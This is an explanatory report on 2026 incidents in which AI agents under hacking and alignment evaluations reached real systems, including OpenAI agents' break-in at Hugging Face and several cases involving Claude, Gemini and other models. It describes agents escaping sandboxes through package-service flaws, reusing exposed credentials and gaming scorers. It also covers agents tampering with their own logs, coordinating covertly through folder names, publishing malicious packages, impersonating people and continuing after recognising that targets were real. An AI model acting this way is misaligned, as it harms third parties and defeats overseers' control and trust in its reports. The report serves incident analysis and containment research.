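# AI agents acting on real systems during evaluations: what the incidents say about catastrophic risk, and what containment standards would require

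## What is an evaluation of an AI agent, and how can it touch real systems?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read files or browse the web and take many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to a user's questions or instructions. Developers test their agents before release, and in several tests in 2026 the agents reached computers that were not part of the test. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which programmers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed its own records and found that Claude had entered the systems of three other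 organisations. Neither company had asked its agents to attack a real organisation.

### What an evaluation measures

Evaluators usually give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as how well it can hack. Other evaluations look for undesirable behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do, or examine a company's safety procedures. Developers consider the results when deciding how to release a model. If a model is very good at hacking, its developer may make the public version decline such work. Companies run many of these tests themselves and also bring in third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that build or run tests on a developer's model.

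A model on its own only produces text, and software called a harness turns that text into action. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads the reply, runs any command it contains, sends back the output, and repeats until the task ends or time runs out. It also determines which actions are possible. In *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 hacking tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran each model they tested in a harness recommended for it, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran in Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they got out in July.

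### One exercise, from prompt to score

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Suppose a test designer invents a parcel company and sets up two machines, one for the agent to work from and one that serves as the company's delivery-tracking server. Before the run starts, a program generates a random string as the flag and stores it on the server in a file that only an administrator can read.

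The short prompt states that the parcel company has a server on this network, that the server holds a secret string, and that the agent's task is to find the string and submit it. The model first replies with a command to see which machines answer. The harness runs the command and returns one address. The model requests the web page at that address, finds a staff login, fails to log in a few times, and then gets in with the administrator's weak password. It reads the file and submits the string. The scorer, a separate program, compares the submission with the stored value and records a success. Real runs are much longer. GPT-5.5 averaged about 375 calls to the model per ExploitGym task, under a two-hour limit.

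A matching string proves that the agent got in, but not how, so Wang and colleagues added a judge, another AI agent that reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted as successes, and Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. In most of the runs that did not count, the agents had found and used some other weakness. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of ability in its own right, which seems fair. It is also a concern for anyone who has to keep an agent inside a test, because an open-ended instruction to find the flag puts no limit on where the agent may look. A task needs a scope, meaning a statement of the systems and actions it permits. The prompts in Anthropic's three cases set no limits on where Claude could search.

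### Why developers switch the safeguards off

A released model comes with classifiers that block dangerous requests, system prompts that set rules, and monitoring that detects misuse. If a developer leaves these safeguards on during a hacking test, the test mostly measures the safeguards. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default safety filters, but every attempt failed with the filters on. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration.

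A developer who saw only that result would learn very little about what the model could do for someone who found a way round the filters. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it measures the underlying ability partly to design appropriate safeguards, and Anthropic gives much the same reason. Developers remove the safeguards during the test so that they can decide which ones the model needs, and it is hard to see how else they could find out.

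A model can still refuse tasks after its safeguards are removed, because training can leave it with a tendency to refuse that cannot be switched off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents also had their usual safety training. But this training gives little protection when the prompt tells the model to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes testing without safeguards as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", where containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's effects inside the test environment whatever the agent tries. Anthropic also believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. If that is right, the tests relied on the test environment alone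 for protection that several layers provide in ordinary use, while the agent was under instructions to act like an attacker.

### The parts of a test environment

The parcel exercise needed two machines and a scorer. A working environment at a large developer has more parts, some of which may be dangerous even though they look routine.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is meant to keep that code away from everything outside. OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated compartment on a shared machine, with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software. The practice target is separate from the agent's workspace. In ExploitGym, the agent can reach the target only through an exposed entry point, with the rights of an ordinary user, and can ask a controller to reset the target to a clean state.

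Most programming work depends on software packages, which programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. Agents in a sealed sandbox cannot do that, so OpenAI ran an internal service, using a product called Artifactory, that supplied packages without letting the containers contact the registries. Some workloads also had a web cache, which fetched internet content for the agent under central rules.

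Logs record what the agent wrote and did and which connections its machine made, but they help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 runs. It began that review on July 23, although the earliest incident dated from April.

The network boundary is the set of rules that determines what traffic from the sandbox can reach. OpenAI managed it separately from the containers and made it stricter for some workloads than for others, since some tasks needed packages or browsing and others needed neither. The package service complicates this boundary because it must accept requests from the sandbox and has connections that the sandbox lacks. If an agent can get the service to fetch something other than a package, it can reach other networks through the service even though no rule allows the sandbox itself to connect to them. Outbound access therefore has to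 mean any route by which a sandbox can reach other networks, including a route through another service.

### Three routes to a real system

The agent in the parcel exercise could reach somebody's real server if the internet connection were left open by mistake. The agent is told that it has no internet access, and the person who configured the machine believes this too. The agent looks for the parcel company, finds a real business with the same name and attacks it. Something close to this happened with Claude Opus 4.7 in an environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners, after a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet reachable. Claude did not have to escape from anything. Realistic details did not show Claude that it had reached a real system, because designers deliberately make these exercises realistic.

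An agent can also break through a closed boundary, which takes skill because it has to defeat a control. In July, OpenAI's controls denied its agents a direct connection to the public internet, and the agents reached it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service. Checking the configuration beforehand can catch a connection that someone forgot to close, but it may not reveal a flaw that nobody has discovered.

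Internet access can also be part of the task. Suppose the parcel agent is allowed to browse the web for technical documentation, finds somebody's password on a public page, and logs in with it. The agent has gone outside its scope even though every network rule worked as intended. On May 13, an OpenAI agent with permitted web access used a Hugging Face user's access token, a kind of password, while looking for a missing file. The token was already exposed on the internet. On May 26, other agents with web access found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. Both incidents were separate from the July evaluations but took place in the same research environment.

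A real incident can involve more than one route. After OpenAI's agents broke the barrier in July, they also used credentials that people had left exposed. How an agent got out also does not determine how to judge what it did next. Anthropic regards its three cases as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the model's alignment, since Claude took an open path after a prompt had told it that no such path existed. That is a convincing account of how Claude got out, but it explains Claude's later conduct less well, because Opus 4.7 carried on after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

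Security flaws in sandboxes mattered less when agents could do little to exploit them. An expert whom Scientific American interviewed about the Hugging Face attack attributed the change to the models, which have become capable enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems.

### What "loss of control" means

Commentators have called these incidents a "loss of control", but the phrase has no settled meaning. According to *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, some researchers use it to mean a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, while others use it to mean humanity losing power very gradually.

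The two most influential definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a synthesis of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps the core of this definition and adds that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, sets a lower threshold. Its first thematic brief, published on September 21, 2026, applies the term wherever people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came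 Together in 2026* (2026).

Under the stricter definition, the Hugging Face attack was not a loss of control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the model never left OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI still had a way to regain control, and it took its first containment measures on July 20, after linking its agents to the attack. Under the panel's definition, the attack was arguably a loss of control, at least for a while, because the intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13 and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Hindustan Times summit that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Some of the disagreement about whether anyone lost control in 2026 is probably just about which definition to use.

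Neither definition is meant to cover misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank and it does so, the agent is under the criminal's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classifying loss of control under malfunctions and malicious use as a separate category of risk. The Hugging Face attack differs from misuse in that it consisted of what OpenAI called "dangerous actions that no human directed".

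Ordinary software faults are harder to separate, because they are malfunctions too. The UN brief offers a way to do it, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system that is not pursuing a goal goes wrong through ignorance, misunderstanding or chance, and making it more competent often helps. The brief uses "misalignment" for cases where a capable system's actions all work towards a goal that conflicts with what its users intend, and in those cases more competence can make things worse. One test is therefore whether a more competent system would have caused less trouble. The live connection at Irregular was an ordinary fault that a careful check would have removed, but the way OpenAI's agents worked around their restrictions was not an ordinary fault.

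The setting matters as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues point to the importance of the systems an AI touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. A sandbox is supposed to make the first two negligible, which makes it reasonable to let the agent run almost any command. If the sandbox turns out to have a way out, the agent still has those permissions. In February 2026, before the incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By September Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more guarded about the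 future and gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

### The main cases of 2026

The table covers only cases in which an agent reached an outside system. It omits, for example, a case OpenAI disclosed on November 18, in which an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them.

| Date (2026) | Developer and model | Route | What the agent reached | Source |
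|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Open connection | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its database | Anthropic |
| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Open connection | 15 systems that ran a malicious package, and a security company's infrastructure | Anthropic |
| April to July | Anthropic, internal research model | Open connection | One company's internet-facing application | Anthropic |
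| May 13 and 26 | OpenAI, agents with web access | Granted access used beyond scope | Hugging Face, through users' exposed tokens | OpenAI |
| July 8 to 13 | OpenAI, internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broken barrier | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and one other service | OpenAI |
| Disclosed by September | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open connection | A third party's system and a user's personal information | Hindustan Times |

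## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face is the largest case of 2026 and the one that outsiders can follow most closely. Hugging Face gave its own account in July, and OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked on contract with METR.

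### A routine test with two models

On July 7 OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations that it had paused after an outage. It launched ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents working in parallel, some of them for days. Each agent had instructions to break into its target through one specified vulnerability and a warning that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

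Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff could use it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The remaining 5% or so ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers switched off. Some Sol agents also went out of bounds. One ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others read small amounts of protected data.

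### The package service becomes a message board

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the shared package service's storage, and some reached the internet through the service. On June 26, agents made themselves administrators of the service, and by July 4 they were using it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI brought a fresh copy online on July 6, which wiped the old messages, but the leaders of the response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

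The fresh copy had flaws too. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), agents used it to reach a public website. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the vendor's release notes for a later version listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

That afternoon one agent found it could create folders in the service's storage, which the other agents also used. By 23:00 it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it wrote a request for help in the name of a new folder. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A smaller message board had started a few hours earlier in another part of the service, but most agents came to use this one.

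The agents organised themselves quickly. They set up mailboxes and agreed on rules about who could change shared files. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing messages cryptographically. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own scores.

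Coordination often failed as well. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another tried to force a restart of its own environment after a fellow agent urged it to, and never came back. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some results that none could have reached alone, but they are unsure how much of the activity helped and how much was a distraction.

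Most of this work was aimed at getting a passing score without solving the task as set. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. An agent could have passed by submitting that flag, because OpenAI had left out of its scorer the judge described in the ExploitGym paper. But agents that had read the paper expected the judge to be there and to reject a calculated flag, so the agents spent days on ways to fool the scorer, such as replacing the practice target with an easier one. Some also tampered with the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, and all of these alterations were small-scale tests.

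### The break-in

On July 9 agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The application gave them freer access to the web than the package service did, and they used it as a base for their later actions. That morning the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test with many of the same tasks. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

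On July 10, another agent found user credentials in a public dataset where their owners had exposed them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones, and neither explains the difference. The agent posted what it had found, and other agents spent the day trying to get into private datasets. They got into a few by asking the datasets' owners for access.

At 04:38 on July 11, a doctored dataset uploaded by an agent caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose credentials for the company's production systems, which run its live platform. A second agent repeated the attack and shared the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, raising the share of agents on the board that were taking part from about 20% to over 90%. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.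 Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of linked machines.

By the end, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. On July 13 they modified a private repository and submitted a draft change to its code, which never reached a released product.

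The attack had weakened well before Hugging Face stopped it. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. The remaining agents still did a lot of damage, and they copied the source code almost a day later. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

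### The size of the attack

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most never found the board, so these numbers are weak evidence of how the rest would have behaved if they had. The agents on the board sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, including about 6,000 files that they cut into small pieces to fit into folder names.

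Hugging Face instead counted the attacker's individual actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The timeline starts two days before the break-in, and the early actions took place on other parties' systems as the agents worked towards a base. About 12,700 of the actions fell between July 11 and July 13, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The total of 17,600 therefore includes actions that were not against Hugging Face itself, and it leaves out those the company could not recover.

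### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Meanwhile, some of the agents were attacking OpenAI itself. Starting on July 9, an agent in one run tried to plant a doctored copy of a practice target in the package service, so that OpenAI's systems would load it and give the agent control of its target. The agent got the copy into the service's storage, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything loaded it. On July 13, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw in the package service, stole the key the service used to sign administrators' passes, and made themselves administrators again.

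Hugging Face had shut the agents out by then, but evaluations at OpenAI continued. On July 19, agents used a recently published operating system flaw to break out of a container and take control of the machine it ran on, then moved into connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, in a part that anyone with access to the service could read. They used these to become administrators without needing a new flaw. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as its later model Astra but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

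OpenAI had replaced the package service in early July, but nobody had cleaned up after the July 13 attack. Six days after that attack, a different model used the leftover files to skip much of the work. It needed no contact with the original agents, so stopping them would not have removed that risk.

The July 19 agents got deep into OpenAI's research environment. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created connections that could have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. One agent captured the flag for its assigned task at 17:34. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began to stop the runs while following up an alert from around noon. OpenAI says the activity against its own systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that activity, so the claim is based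 only on OpenAI's account.

### What harm did they do?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the platform). It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. These were probably the most important findings for people outside the company, because a corrupted model or package could have spread to many people who download from the site.

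In July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI's later report confirms that it had. Agents read selected rows of private datasets and downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They also stored what they took in public repositories on Hugging Face. In one case they encrypted a private archive before uploading it, and in another a Sol agent copied rows of a private dataset into a public one. Such copying can expose the data to strangers even if the agent took it only for its test.

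The agents also took full control of the Modal customer's container, although Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. They used an account on another service, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no sign of other damage there. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the matter to the police.

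Neither company's report describes the agents deleting customer data or disabling a platform, but the agents had access that would have allowed much worse damage. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It wrote in its reasoning that doing so was outside its task and ethically risky, and it left the servers running, but it kept using stolen credentials elsewhere. Lasting damage was therefore small partly because of what the agents chose to do, so it is not a reliable measure of how well the defences worked.

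### How the outside investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to look at more data. They worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

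The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the period it would cover, June 26 to July 13. Almost all the material the investigators read dates from July 7 or later. Their remit did not include the training runs, the events of July 19, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not query the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

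OpenAI had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

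The investigation's largest weakness is probably how the transcripts were read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and no team could read over a thousand such transcripts in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch them lying, but are not confident they would have noticed.

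To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence for their figures on how many agents took part and how much they wrote. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less well supported, because it depends much more on the AI readers' interpretation.

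The published accounts also draw on one another. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the break-in from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI used Wijk and colleagues' investigation in its own report. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's account. Agreement among the three should therefore not count as three separate confirmations. However, Hugging Face matched the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal application against its own platform's logs, which is good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why they did it.

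### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI and the outside investigators give different reasons for the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test (Fortune, July 21, 2026). In August it still described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

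| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Finding solutions to the tasks | Understanding the scorer |
| Period covered | April to July, including training | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Records available | Its own system logs, and records of millions of training and evaluation runs | The main message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Main weakness | A company investigating itself | Little time, and heavy reliance on AI readers |

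The investigators' figures come from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An AI reader labelled the motives each agent expressed, and an agent could have several. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. Nobody checked these labels in detail. The categories also overlap, because a record of a successful attempt would show an agent both how to solve the task and what the scorer accepts.

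Those numbers would not settle the question, but the order of events favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags on the night of July 8, well before they broke into Hugging Face, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer key would have been of little use to them. OpenAI's explanation fits the first steps better, because agents were already asking for test material stored on Hugging Face on July 8, and the search for credentials began with a dataset of another model's attempts. OpenAI has far more records than the investigators saw, but its report contains no comparable breakdown of motives.

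Both explanations describe reward hacking, but the difference between them affects what a developer should conclude. If the agents had been looking only for answers, keeping answer keys off outside platforms would have removed most of their reason to attack. That probably would not have been enough here. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, though the investigators found no evidence that it did. Others joined with little more than a hope of finding something useful.

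## What happened in the other cases, and how common are they?

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. In about a day, it found three incidents across six runs. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environments, where the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, although the connection was live.

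### Anthropic's three incidents

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a made-up company whose name was also a real company's domain name. According to Anthropic, in four runs Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target, found that it could reach the real company over the internet, and mistook it for the target. It broke in by basic means, collected credentials and got into a database of live data. In all four runs Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it went on to argue that the real company must be part of the exercise.

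In Claude Mythos 5's incident, a document inside the simulation told new developers at another made-up company to install a software package that did not exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting that company's machines to install it. Opening an account on the registry took considerable effort, and at one point Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

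The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude had not targeted the company and did not know the company existed when it published the package.

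Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that its environment might be real and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof of staging. It never returned to the question. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI's security systems removed the package.

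The third incident involved an internal research model that also failed to reach its intended target. It scanned roughly 9,000 hosts and broke into one company's internet-facing application. For most of the run, it assumed the machines were simulated and its actions were harmless. Then it noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

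The model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic considers this consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning is justified because each model faced a different scenario and saw different signs that its target was real, which could explain the difference equally well. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, yet it took nearly all the unauthorised actions in a British government test that same month.

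### The other cases at Irregular

Irregular also tests models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. The model exploited what appeared to be a basic security flaw and also found credentials, which it used to operate the site.

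Meta confirmed a similar case a few days later. Its model was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also altered the real company's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), and Meta has not explained what the model changed.

Google's cases happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini got into the systems of three companies. In one run, the fictional target again had a real company's name, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two, Gemini searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

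Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini mistook the sites for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they belonged to real companies. Google says that the companies suffered no damage and that it does not regard the behaviour as misalignment. If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did in much the same situation, but the claim that it stopped comes from Google itself.

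### One fault or several?

These disclosures list eight break-ins involving four developers, but they are much weaker evidence of a general problem if one mistake at one evaluator caused all eight. Irregular takes roughly that position in its August statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company maintains that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents".

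The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a company's production database. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed nobody was using, but their check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the agent the target's name and its addresses on Irregular's internal network. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the agent targeted the real domain, usually late in the run, after hundreds of steps.

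The shared name explains Anthropic's first incident, the OpenAI and Meta cases and probably one of Google's. It does not explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 hosts, since neither involved a shared name. Anthropic also states that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim that only one scenario was involved. The two accounts fit together better if there were two faults. Some of Irregular's environments had internet access that the developers did not expect, and one scenario also gave its target a real company's name. All eight cases involved the unexpected internet access, and about half also involved the shared name.

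Critics made a similar point when the statement came out. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also objected that Irregular gave three different explanations for the duplicate name: human oversight, the domain's obscurity, and the continual registration of new domains. The statement does not give the total number of incidents.

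Accounts also differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, and Irregular also calls the access unintentional. But a source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on this. In its statement, Irregular defends controlled internet access as sometimes essential for realism. If the source is right, the underlying problem was that the companies had not agreed on the set-up, which a purely technical check might not have caught.

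Either way, the eight cases are little better than one or two as evidence of how often test environments fail. Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain, so if the company with the shared name is the same one each time, the eight break-ins affected about five organisations. The cases are better evidence of what agents do when they find an open connection, because four developers trained the models separately and all of the models attacked somebody. They show less about hacking skill, since by Irregular's account the real domain lacked several common protections and most leading models could easily break into it.

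### AISI's tests with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release, had a case with a different cause. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) by running seven models on them 122 times. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. The agents therefore didn't need to escape or find a connection that someone had left open. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers.

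In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had sent.

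GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in one run. It reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, although OpenAI reports that the set-up did not work.

AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being careful. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and AISI has not established when, if ever, they did. The task prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet.

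Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The agent also affected other runs by leaving accounts and files that later agents found and used, and public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge.

### Cases outside hacking tests

Agents can behave this way without being given a hacking task. In October, agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing the agents for undesirable behaviour in an alignment evaluation. The company told them to retrieve the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and to never stop and never give up.

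On October 20 about 40 agents began searching Epoch's site for administrators' credentials and evaluation logs. Epoch's staff noticed and gave the agents a way to message them. Over three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some written as if from Epoch employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. They also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that there were three events in all and that the agents reached no private data.

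The next day the two organisations agreed to continue the experiment on a local copy of the site. Several agents still went looking for the real site and got around successive network blocks. They also turned a store of software packages into a shared message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Even in environments with no internet connection, some tried to disable what they thought was the control blocking them. Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and admits it did not ask for Epoch's permission beforehand.

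Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent* (2026) notes that Epoch has not verified which models took part. If the description is accurate, this case is evidence against attributing the other incidents to missing safeguards or to instructions to hack. But the agents were given an impossible task and ordered never to give up, which is close to deliberate provocation, so the case is weak evidence of how the same model would handle an ordinary request.

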